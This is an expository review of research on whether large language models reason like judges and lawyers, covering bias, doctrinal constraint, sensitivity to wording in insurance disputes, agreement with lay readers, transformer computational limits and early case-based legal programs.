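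Models can also respond to facts that should be irrelevant. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested several models for two human biases. The halo effect here means letting someone's prestige influence a judgment about them. The virtuous victim effect means thinking better of someone's character because they have suffered a wrong. The models showed a smaller halo effect than people but a larger virtuous victim effect. Results varied between models, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

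So a model's lack of response to one sympathetic defendant isn't evidence that nothing outside the law can affect its decisions. GPT-4o may have ignored the war-crimes defendant's character because legal texts often say that such facts don't matter on appeal. Its training text may contain fewer warnings against letting admiration for a victim affect a decision.

### Whether legal doctrine constrains a model

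Legal realists have long suspected that judges reach a result first and use doctrine to justify it. Others think that having to justify a decision in legal terms limits which results a judge can reach. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) ask whether this requirement also constrains LLMs that help judges. They point out that many other constraints on judges, such as hope of promotion and reputation among colleagues, don't apply to models. A court can still require a model to give its reasons in terms of legal doctrine.

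Engel and colleagues gave models 13 cases from the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention protects. Under six conditions, the models had to predict the Court's decision and its reasons.

In the baseline condition, the model got the case without any doctrine. In the second, the prompt also set out the Court's four stages of analysis: whether the article applies, whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was justified, and what follows. The other four conditions used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant material and adds it to the prompt. One program picked passages from the Court's guide to Article 11 by their similarity to the case. Another followed a map of the doctrine that linked each stage to its legal questions and leading precedents. The last two conditions combined these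 sources. One placed them side by side, and the other had an LLM merge them into a plan for analysing the case.

Engel and colleagues report that the most advanced models performed impressively even without retrieval, but that retrieval brought their outcomes and reasons significantly closer to the Court's. They see this as relevant to the dispute about judges. If a model reaches its decisions in some other way and adds doctrine only for show, supplying doctrine should hardly improve its predictions.

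However, the models may have improved simply because the Court's guide contains information about how it decides, and their task was to predict its decisions. That information could improve predictions without constraining the models in any legal sense. The baseline also wasn't free of doctrine, because the models were trained on legal texts, and GPT-5.4 used the Court's steps even when the prompt didn't describe them.

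None of the six conditions tried to push a model toward one side. Doing so would test constraint more directly, since Engel and colleagues worry about ideological bias and about parties who write their submissions to manipulate a model. Researchers could add slanted wording to a case and check whether the doctrinal material reduces its influence. To learn whether doctrine constrains models as it constrains judges, they would also need judges to decide the same slanted cases with and without a duty to give reasons. The human benchmark in this experiment was the Court's published judgments, written by judges who all had that duty.

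The evidence on outcomes is also limited, because there are only 13 cases and each accounts for nearly 8 percentage points of a model's score. Engel and colleagues guard carefully against memorisation by basing their main analysis on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended before the Court decided the test cases. They also tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which may have been trained on the judgments. They argue that a model that had memorised the judgments well should have scored almost perfectly without any help.

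An LLM graded the models' reasons against the Court's on eight criteria, such as legal accuracy and depth of analysis. Raina and colleagues found that LLM grading can be unreliable in human-rights cases. Their three LLM graders agreed with one another, but their grades correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with those of students who marked the same texts. This may be partly because the students barely agreed on exact scores for thoroughness. But the LLM graders ranked the different prompts consistently, so Engel and colleagues' comparison between conditions is probably more reliable than the grades.

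In Raina and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, spelling out the Court's steps didn't improve GPT-5.4's verdicts. The retrieval programs supplied passages and precedents relevant to the particular case, while a list of steps adds little to what a model already has. Both findings would make sense if models have often learned the form of the doctrine but lack some of the detail.

### Why models might decide like formalists

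Posner and Saran suggest that training is the cause. LLMs learn from judicial opinions, which don't always give the real reasons for a decision, and from textbooks that describe judges as following the law. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner called this account the "official story" of law. In the war-crimes experiment, for example, the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character, so a model trained on them would have learned to discuss the precedent instead.

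Developers' later training may add to this. Posner and Saran suspect it includes something like a guardrail in favour of the rule of law. Neither explanation makes formalism a fixed part of how LLMs work, and Katz and Zamir's justice instruction shows that a prompt can override it. It may be more accurate to say that models decide by the law when a question looks legal, unless the prompt instructs otherwise.

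Instructions can't be the whole explanation, however. The judges and students in the war-crimes experiment were also asked to decide an appeal, and the judges still responded to the defendant. Models take the task more literally than judges do, and that difference still needs explaining. Judges may consider things that nobody mentioned because they have seen how their decisions affect people, or because they can't help reacting to a person they like or dislike. A model that has learned mostly from written law would lack both that experience and that reaction.

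GPT-4o resembled the students only in that precedent affected its decisions and sympathy didn't. Each factor could either matter or not, so there were four possible patterns, and matching one of them isn't much evidence of a shared way of thinking. Spamann and Klöhn also recorded which documents each person opened, which gave them further evidence that judges and students approached the file differently. GPT-4o received its materials as text in a prompt, so it left no comparable record.

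A similarity between students and models could explain the pattern. Law schools reward students for finding and applying the rule, developers reward models for answers that graders accept, and neither students nor models have had to sentence anyone. But a student could come to ignore sympathy by learning that it is improper, and a model by learning that legal texts rarely mention it. Both would decide this appeal the same way, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

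### Whether departing from the rule is a mistake or a skill

In the war-crimes appeal, it is easy to argue that the judges were wrong to let the defendant's character influence them. Character had nothing to do with the legal issue, and two defendants with the same legal claim should get the same answer. The judges also didn't mention character in their reasons, so a party couldn't challenge its influence and a higher court couldn't review it. On this view, GPT-4o did what the judges were supposed to do.

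In the car accident case, too, some of the departures look like ordinary errors rather than wisdom. Posner said in his lecture that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. The experiment may make them look worse than they are in court, where federal judges normally have more than 50 minutes and have clerks to research such questions.

Posner and Saran lean instead toward the view that a model that decides as law students do lacks a skill that judges have. They assume that experienced judges are better at judging than students are. In the lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If judges depart from the rules and students don't, departing may be part of what judges have learned, because a rule applied strictly can produce an unjust result that its makers didn't foresee.

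Judges are plausibly better than students overall, but they could still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. Posner and Saran need evidence that these departures from the rules improved the judges' decisions. Applying a rule isn't obviously unjust just because a war-crimes defendant is portrayed sympathetically.

If departing from rules is a skill, judges should tend to do it in the same cases, those where the rule works badly. The car accident case offers a little support for this. Many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to cap it, and Klerman and Spamann detected some bias in favour of plaintiffs. The judges may have shared a sense that an injured person should recover the whole loss, but they may equally have shared a prejudice against caps, which a legislature is entitled to adopt.

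Posner also prefers human judges for a reason that would hold even if a model scored perfectly on the choice-of-law case. He told his audience that in a close case, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". That is a point about who should hold power rather than about accuracy.

Researchers could test for the skill more directly by writing pairs of cases in which the same clear rule gives a result that nearly everyone finds unjust in the first case but works well in the second. Independent lawyers would confirm the difference beforehand. Skilled judges should depart from the rule mostly in the first kind of case. Judges who merely respond to sympathy would depart from it whenever they liked the party, even where the rule works well. A model with the same skill should distinguish the two kinds of case without being told whether to decide by law or by justice.

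## Agreement with lay readers and stability under rewording

Katz and Zamir changed the models' decisions by telling them to decide by justice instead of law, but this changed the question the models had to answer. Researchers can also reword a question without changing its meaning, for example by asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?" about whether an insurance clause covers a claim. Someone who understands the clause shouldn't change her mind because of the new wording. If a model's verdict changes, something other than the clause probably affected it.

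Stability isn't enough, because a model that found every claim covered would be perfectly stable. Researchers also need to check that the verdicts change when the facts do, and that they match the verdicts of the relevant people, who are lay speakers when the question is about ordinary meaning.

### Nine ways to ask about one claim

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies both checks to 138 short insurance disputes. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". He files a claim after a minor accident damages the GPS navigation system in his car. The prompt contains an instruction to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory", followed by a question about Steve's claim in one of nine formats.

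| Question | Answer that means "covered" | How often models went against their own majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is Steve not covered, yes or no? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that Steve is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that Steve is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that Steve is covered? | No | 61% |
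| Do you disagree that Steve is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Choose: A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A | 39% |
| Choose: A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B | 24% |

A model's majority verdict on a dispute is the one it gave in most of the nine formats. The percentages cover all 2,070 pairings of the 15 models with the 138 disputes.

Fourteen of the models were open, with up to 70 billion weights. Some were only pretrained, while others were also instruction-tuned. The fifteenth was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Purushothama and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next token, so the results didn't depend on random sampling.

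Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations produced the same verdict in all nine formats. On average, 32% of a model's answers went against its own majority verdict, compared with about 36% if every answer were a coin toss.

GPT-4 was more consistent than the count of nine suggests. It gave the same verdict in every format on only 5 of the 138 disputes, but on 125 the verdict was the same in at least seven formats. When Purushothama and colleagues left out the four formats that caused the most trouble, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all the others on 92 disputes. Three of the four omitted formats use "disagree" or "not", and Purushothama and colleagues accept that the one with both is hard even for people. But the fourth is a plain choice between A and B, which shouldn't confuse anyone who understands the policy.

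### Models that gave one answer to almost everything

In the plain yes-or-no format, six of the 15 models each gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those gave it on all 138. In 84 of the disputes, most people thought that the policy covered the claim, and in the other 54 most thought that it didn't. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks, because a model that nearly always gives the same verdict will still match the majority on some disputes.

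A model can appear unstable under rewording even if it gives the same replies every time. By the table above, a model that answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question and "B" to every lettered choice, regardless of the dispute, would find Steve covered in five formats and not covered in four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, more than any other model. It may have been giving the same replies throughout, ignoring both the policy and the wording of the question, while the reversed questions turned those replies into opposite verdicts.

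A model can also look stable because it gives the same answer regardless of the claim. Llama-8B-Instruct accounted for three of the nine unanimous results, but in the plain format it classified none of the 138 claims as covered.

### Agreement with lay readers

In a Supreme Court argument quoted by Purushothama and colleagues, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Brandon Waldon and colleagues ran a similar poll in 2023 for the insurance disputes. More than 1,300 people took part, and about 30 answered each question.

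Purushothama and colleagues measured how well a model's probabilities predicted the share of people who thought a claim was covered. They used *R*², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line prediction accounts for. In their best formats, GPT-4 reached 0.60 and Llama-70B-Instruct 0.52, which correspond to correlations of about 0.77 and 0.72. No other model got above 0.27, even in its best format. In one format, Llama-70B-Instruct's probability of "covered" fell as the share of people who said "covered" rose.

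GPT-4's probabilities could predict the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, but only with a cut-off chosen using people's answers. Always predicting "covered" would be right in 61%. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong in one in six cases defeats its purpose.

In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), Eric Martínez found similar numbers but drew the opposite conclusion. He used disputes about ordinary meaning that American courts had already decided. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of these disputes, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez also surveyed judges and lawyers, who often disagreed with lay people too. He concluded that LLMs can track the lay consensus at least as well as the courts do.

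Martínez's comparison is more useful to a judge who would otherwise guess what ordinary speakers think. But a judge who consults GPT-4 gets no reliable warning about which answers are wrong.

Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because people and GPT-4 were asked different questions. In one example, Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, presumably because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". GPT-4's prompt told it to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub in the house is an internal source. Waldon and colleagues didn't give people that instruction, but asked them whether the policy covered the claim and also let them answer "can't decide".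 A person who received GPT-4's prompt and took it literally might have agreed with GPT-4.

### Paraphrases and repeated questions

Jonathan Choi tested a wider range of wordings in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and measured how the relative probability of the two answers varied. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that the models' judgments were considerably sensitive to wording across models and training methods. They add that some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a few may have changed the question.

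In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman object that Choi reports how widely the answers spread, but not how often the verdict flips. If paraphrasing moves the probability of "covered" between 70% and 95%, "covered" is always the more probable answer. A narrower range, from 45% to 55%, may flip the verdict repeatedly. The objection doesn't apply to the nine-format experiment, which did count verdicts.

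In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial models a summary of a case and asked which party should win. The same model sometimes gave different answers to exactly the same prompt. Researchers who reword a question therefore need to know how often the verdict changes without rewording. These were whole cases with several issues, and a model might be less consistent on a close appeal than on the question about Steve's GPS.

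In a separate paper, Waldon and colleagues deliberately made subtle edits to two questions about ordinary meaning until a model gave the opposite answers. This can't show how often a change of wording matters when nobody is seeking a particular answer, but lawyers do choose their wording to help their side. A party could try many prompts and show the court only the one that favoured its case, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

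### Newer models

GPT-4 and the open models in the nine-format experiment are now old. In a follow-up with new human judgments, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but according to Purushothama and colleagues, its correlation with human judgments was still lacking. *Speaking of Language* (2026) summarises this work a little more favourably, reporting that leading models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones and correlate with people to some degree, but still sometimes give an implausible answer.

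Other experiments suggest that stability depends on the model and the task. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote the facts in LegalBench questions as a calm lay person might describe them, and again as a distressed one might. The rewriting had almost no effect on one of three frontier models but made a significant difference to at least one other. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning and found that logically irrelevant features heavily influenced them. The models labelled fewer than 70% of the items correctly, and some mid-sized models without reasoning did better than open models with it. So reasoning before answering probably helps with reworded insurance questions, but it doesn't guarantee stability in other legal tasks.

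### The case for consulting a model

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, Judge Newsom considered whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping." He reasoned that LLMs can usefully predict how ordinary people use words because they train on everything from dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) quotes his conclusion, "a pretty firm 'maybe.'" In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether "physically restrained" describes someone threatened with a gun. Newsom again asked LLMs for the phrase's ordinary meaning, but he suggested using them only as an aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

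Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond pretraining because Newsom's argument relies on the amount of text in pretraining. Their results are good evidence that a large amount of text isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about the chatbots a judge would use, which have much more training. Newsom asked for a meaning, which he could compare with dictionaries and apply himself, whereas Purushothama and colleagues asked for a verdict in all nine formats. A model could define "accessory" consistently and still have trouble with "do you disagree that Steve is not covered?"

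Arbel and Hoffman had argued more broadly in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that LLMs could help courts read contracts. They didn't claim that the models were perfectly accurate, but argued that a method is worth using if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. A judge can also choose the dictionary that supports a preferred reading, and nobody can test a judge's intuition by running it again with the question reversed. Under this standard, the instability of LLMs matters only if it is worse than that of the methods they would replace, and the nine-format experiment didn't test any of those methods.

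In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel then tried to reproduce published findings about lay people by repeating the experiments with simulated participants. Each simulated participant is a model run that starts from a detailed description of a person, and one experiment used 127 of them. In experiments on contracts, lay people rate a term highest on legal enforceability, lower on consent and lowest on fairness. Arbel checked whether the models put the three ratings in the same order. Patel and colleagues describe his research as initial evidence that chatbots reflect some of the concepts people use in legal judgments.

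A model's ratings can fall in the same order as people's even when the ratings differ. Arbel points out that testing whether models' ratings move in the same direction as people's largely avoids the question of whether a model's 4 means the same as a person's 4. But a policymaker would probably rely on how high or low the ratings are.

Patel and colleagues compared levels directly. They asked 26 models and about 250 people for 25 reasonable quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Another 250 or so people gave ideal quantities instead. They conclude that the models broadly track people, although the models' and people's answers for reasonable quantities showed statistically significant differences on 23 of the 25 questions. Each model answered each question 20 times, giving about 520 answers per question, so even fairly small differences would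 be significant. The answers were far apart on only four questions.

One of those four was how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. The median answer was 10 days among people and 90 among models. Federal law generally sets a 90-day period for carrying out a removal order, so the models may have been repeating a legal figure that most lay people don't know. Nearly every model also answered 24 hours for the landlord's notice, a common figure in American tenancy statutes. If the models were repeating legal figures, knowing more law made them worse at representing lay opinion. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to everyone else's, which matters if a court wants to know what ordinary people think.

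### Recovering a hidden clause

Most of these comparisons have no correct answer apart from what people say. Grimmelmann and colleagues made this a central objection in *Generative Misinterpretation*, writing that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". In August 2026, Arbel and Hoffman responded with an experiment in which the correct answer is known. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict its effect from the rest of the document.

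One contract was between a rapper and a booking agency. In the invented dispute, the rapper cancels a show after a fall, and readers choose among four answers to whether the agency still gets its commission. Under the hidden clause, the agency gets it unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation. Another part of the contract gave a strong hint by stating that a cancellation doesn't affect the agency's right to commission.

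In the main experiment, which used three contracts, lay people recovered the hidden term about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. Random guesses would be right about a quarter of the time. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote parts of a contract, the models' predictions changed as the new wording implied, so the models were using the text. The models probably did not succeed by recalling the contracts, because Arbel and Hoffman chose documents from a court database that is hard to copy. They found only one of the three contracts freely available elsewhere, and the models consistently failed on that one.

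Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the specific wording. The models were almost perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal and about 60% accurate when it was unusual. No human group did as well on the unusual clauses, but courts are more likely to need help with unusual bargains than with standard ones.

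The experiment is good evidence that models can extract information from contracts. It is also evidence against treating models as lay readers, since they got 88% right and lay people got about half right. The models' higher accuracy is an advantage for Arbel and Hoffman, who want to know what the parties intended. But a judge looking for ordinary meaning wants to know what an ordinary reader would take from the text, and a model that extracts much more from it could mislead her.

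Grimmelmann and colleagues' objections also still hold in part. Purushothama and colleagues summarise them as a reliability gap, because LLMs' answers aren't always consistent, and an epistemic gap, because a plausible answer doesn't necessarily measure what people mean. The hidden clauses help to close the epistemic gap about what the parties wrote, but they don't show what a disputed word means once everyone can read it. Arbel and Hoffman also concede that a clause the parties wrote may leave more traces in the rest of the contract than one they never wrote. Other objections to machine interpretation concern what these systems are, and would apply even to a perfectly accurate model.

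### Why agreement was higher for text and purpose

GPT-4's best correlation with people on the insurance disputes was about 0.77, while the median in the second text-and-purpose experiment was about 0.91. The most obvious explanation is that most of the insurance models were small and several had no instruction training, while Nunes and colleagues used much newer chatbots. This probably explains why the smallest models did so badly. It is less convincing for GPT-5, which was steadier than GPT-4 on the insurance questions but still didn't agree closely with people.

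The choice of cases probably matters more. Nunes and colleagues correlated averages for 16 vignettes. In half of these, text and purpose agree, and these easy cases make a high correlation easier to reach. The 138 insurance disputes depend on the meaning of dozens of different words, such as "accessory", "sudden" and "glass", and a model can get any of them wrong.

Averaging also helps. Nunes and colleagues averaged many runs of each model, whereas Purushothama and colleagues used one set of probabilities per question. GPT-4's probabilities were often more extreme than people's opinions. On the best-fitting line, as GPT-4's probability that a claim is covered rises from 0 to 100%, the share of people who say "covered" rises by only about 52 percentage points.

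Chance variation among the 30 or so people who answered each question explains little of the gap. If the true shares had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across disputes, and a model predicted them exactly, its predictions would correlate at about 0.95 with the shares observed in samples of this size.

The tasks also differed. The text-and-purpose vignettes state the rule's purpose, and people and models answered the same question. In the insurance disputes, readers had to work out what a phrase was meant to cover, and only the models received the instruction about ordinary speakers. Researchers could check how much this matters by giving current models the exact question people answered.

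### Whether people are any steadier

People's answers depend on wording too. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and that double negatives cause mistakes. Legal verdicts also change with factors that shouldn't matter. In the time-pressure experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, the hurried and delayed groups differed by 15 percentage points on text-only cases. A model shouldn't have to be more consistent than people to count as reasoning like them, although a court might still want it to be.

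No one seems to have published measurements of how people respond to the insurance disputes across the nine formats. Waldon and colleagues used only one wording, so their data measure how much people disagree with one another, but not how much each person's answer would change if the question were reworded. The claim that models are more sensitive to wording than people are is therefore plausible but untested on these items.

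Researchers could easily run this test by randomly assigning people to the nine formats and comparing the share who find each claim covered. The results would be a fair standard for a model that stands in for a crowd. For a model that stands in for a single reader, researchers would need to ask the same person about the same dispute in two formats, far enough apart in time that she doesn't repeat her earlier answer. People would probably have trouble with "do you disagree that Steve is not covered?" much as the models did. The plain choice between A and B would be more informative, because the models contradicted their own majority verdict 39% of the time in that format, and few people would have any reason to do so.

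## What the design and training of the systems imply

Some arguments about whether LLMs can reason like lawyers are based on how developers build and train the models, so they would apply no matter how good the models' answers were. Assessing these arguments requires some detail about what a transformer does with a legal question.

### One question through a transformer

Suppose a prompt contains the notice "No Dogs Permitted", followed by the facts about Derek and his guide dog and a request for a rating from 1 to 7. A program splits the text into tokens, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers, such as 32 or 80.

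Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which lets each position draw on other positions in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define what one attention head produces at position *i* as a weighted average:

output(*i*) = Σ*ⱼ* *w*(*i*, *j*) · *v*(*j*), where *w*(*i*, *j*) = *s*(*i*, *j*) / Σ*ₖ* *s*(*i*, *k*).

Here *v*(*j*) is the information at position *j*, and *s*(*i*, *j*) is a score for its relevance to position *i*. Suppose that for the word "dog" in Derek's story, "guide" scores 6, "blind" 3, "Permitted" 1 and everything else 0. The head then passes on a mixture that is 60% "guide", 30% "blind" and 10% "Permitted". A real head computes the scores from weights set in training. The second part of the layer transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers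 at the final position into probabilities for each possible next token, such as the digit 2.

In most LLMs, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The numbers at the notice therefore don't change when Derek's dog appears later in the text, though later positions can draw on the notice in every layer. Information also moves only from lower layers to higher ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer prompt adds positions to this computation but no layers. To compute in more steps, the model has to produce a token and run again on the text that includes it.

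*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's depth as the longest sequence of basic operations, such as additions, that it can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next. The paper gives an upper limit of 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, at the maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations.

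*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that this depth has grown slowly across open models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So progress on legal tests since GPT-4 probably comes more from training and chains of thought than from greater depth in a single pass.

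Some language models work differently. Recurrent networks carry a hidden state from one token to the next, so they can compute for longer without writing anything readable. DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion model, revises many tokens at once over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's depth is at most 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if the text between rounds counts as unreadable, but 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

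### How people handle the same question

A person reading Derek's case takes in a few words at a time and can go back to the notice after learning about the dog. Human working memory holds only a few items, so a lawyer with a long file makes notes. A transformer doesn't need notes to keep the notice available, because every layer can draw on it. But it does need to write to compute for longer than one pass allows, whereas a person can think about a case for an hour without writing. So a lawyer's notes and a model's chain of thought may look similar but serve partly different purposes.

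These differences suggest that people and models should make different mistakes. Thirty irrelevant facts should hinder a person more than a model. A rule that takes thirty dependent steps to apply should be especially hard for a model that has to answer immediately. The prediction about irrelevant facts is less certain, because models can also miss relevant facts in long prompts.

Law students and LLMs both learn from large amounts of legal text, but teachers also question students about their reasoning, and young lawyers see what happens to their clients. A model is scored only on the text it predicts or writes. Judges also sign their decisions, which higher courts can reverse and other lawyers criticise. A model isn't accountable in these ways, although its developer may retrain it after a bad answer.

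It is hard to infer from such differences how anyone reaches a particular verdict. Judges and law students have the same kind of brain, yet they responded to different facts in the war-crimes appeal.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) *k* of its inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended Merrill and Sabharwal's result to much higher precision.

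Tracing a painting's ownership through a long list of sales, when some of the sellers no longer owned it, is a legal problem that probably falls outside TC⁰. You can find the present owner by going through the sales in order and updating the owner after each valid one. Computer scientists call this kind of task simulating a finite-state machine. Under standard conjectures, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do such tasks in general for lists of every length if it has to answer immediately.

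Writing intermediate text raises the limit on what a transformer can compute. In Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 results, how far it rises depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the prompt. Some of these results assume a slightly idealised transformer.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to the logarithm of the prompt's length | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
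| In proportion to the prompt's length | Any finite-state task, including the list of sales |
| As a power of the prompt's length | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limit for immediate answers applies to exact solutions for inputs of unlimited length, but real cases are finite. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough for finite-state tasks with inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for inputs of up to about 440,000. If each sale took one symbol, 80 layers could handle the ownership history of any real painting. Training might still fail to find the solution, although in their experiments the depth models needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory.

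So these theorems don't show that LLMs are unable to apply legal rules. Derek's case seems to need only a few dependent steps.

Mathematics problems often need more steps. When He and colleagues erased open reasoning models' chains of thought before the final answer, accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. But in Madur's moral scenarios, reasoning seldom changed the majority verdict. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and methods. Short vignettes about rules are probably closer to the moral scenarios, while a long tax calculation may be closer to the mathematics problems.

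In the 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also describe how to construct a transformer that can carry out any TC⁰ circuit written into its prompt. One transformer with fixed weights can therefore follow a vast number of different procedures, so the fact that an LLM is a transformer is very weak evidence about which procedure it uses on a legal question.

### Programs that argue by comparing cases

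The designers of older legal programs, by contrast, chose the procedure and made it resemble a lawyer's. The best known of these programs is HYPO, which Ashley and Rissland (1987) describe in *Compare and Contrast*. It argues disputes about trade secrets, which American law protects if the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep them secret. HYPO compares cases along dimensions, which are aspects of a dispute that can strengthen or weaken one side's position. One dimension is how many outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret, since telling more outsiders weakens the plaintiff's claim.

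Ashley and Rissland's worked example comes from a real case in which Crown Industries sued Kawneer for taking its secrets. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and sold it to five shops. It had also disclosed information about the pack to a third party and to Kawneer, which later brought out a competing product. HYPO constructs an argument in three steps.

The system first generates an argument for the defendant, Kawneer, citing *Midland-Ross*, in which the defendant won after the plaintiff had told outsiders its secret. Its response for the plaintiff, Crown, distinguishes that case because the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders and Crown had told only five or seven (the paper gives both figures). The response also cites *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite having told 6,000. The system's rebuttal for Kawneer is that the outsiders in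 *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, while those in Crown's case had not.

HYPO also generates changes to the facts that would alter the argument. If the people Crown told had promised confidentiality, *Data General* would share two dimensions with Crown's case, and *Midland-Ross* only one. *Data General* would then be the closest precedent, and Crown's position would be much stronger.

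CATO, a successor from the 1990s, replaced dimensions with legal factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines a factor as a stereotypical pattern of facts that favours one side. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests LLMs on this kind of reasoning, lists some of CATO's factors with their rationales. One factor favours the defendant if the plaintiff disclosed product information to the defendant in negotiations, because the plaintiff "gave his property away". Others favour the plaintiff if the defendant paid the plaintiff's former employee to switch jobs, or if there was a nondisclosure agreement.

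Suppose a plaintiff won an earlier case that had all three of these factors, and a new case has the negotiations and the agreement but no payment to an employee. The new plaintiff cites the earlier case, and the defendant points to the missing payment. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), CATO uses a hierarchy of factors to decide whether the plaintiff can play down such a difference. Another factor can replace the payment only if both fall under the same more general heading.

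Both programs are human-like by design, at least in the arguments they produce. HYPO chose *Midland-Ross* as Kawneer's best case, and the real court cited it too. But HYPO finds precedents by sorting a whole collection of cases, which a lawyer may not do, so its reasoning may still differ from a lawyer's.

The programs also depended on people to read and code the cases by hand, and HYPO's collection had only 33 cases. Coding a case requires legal judgment. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explains that, in a factor-based system, a few disclosures may count for neither side, more may produce a factor for the defendant, and disclosure to the public produces a stronger one. Someone coding Crown's case would have to decide which of these describes selling a sealed power pack to five shops. The court held that the sales were a public disclosure, even though an engineer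 might have had to take a pack apart to find the secret. Neither program could have made that decision from the court file.

An LLM can take an unprocessed court file as input, but nobody wrote a procedure for it to follow. It could in principle have learned to compare factors, because checking whether two cases share a factor, or whether one set of factors contains another, needs only a shallow circuit. Researchers have begun to look for CATO's factors inside models.

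### Whether the design rules out interpretation

Janeček thinks it is a category mistake to call an LLM's statistical processing of legal texts "interpretation" in the lawyer's sense. Lawyers identify issues, find materials and read them closely, which he argues is a different kind of activity from processing text in bulk. He would still let a model rank readings that a lawyer has proposed. For "no vehicles in the park", the lawyer might propose that the rule bans all motorised transport, all wheeled conveyances except wheelchairs, or anything that can carry people or goods. The model would then estimate the probability that each reading is closely related to the original text.

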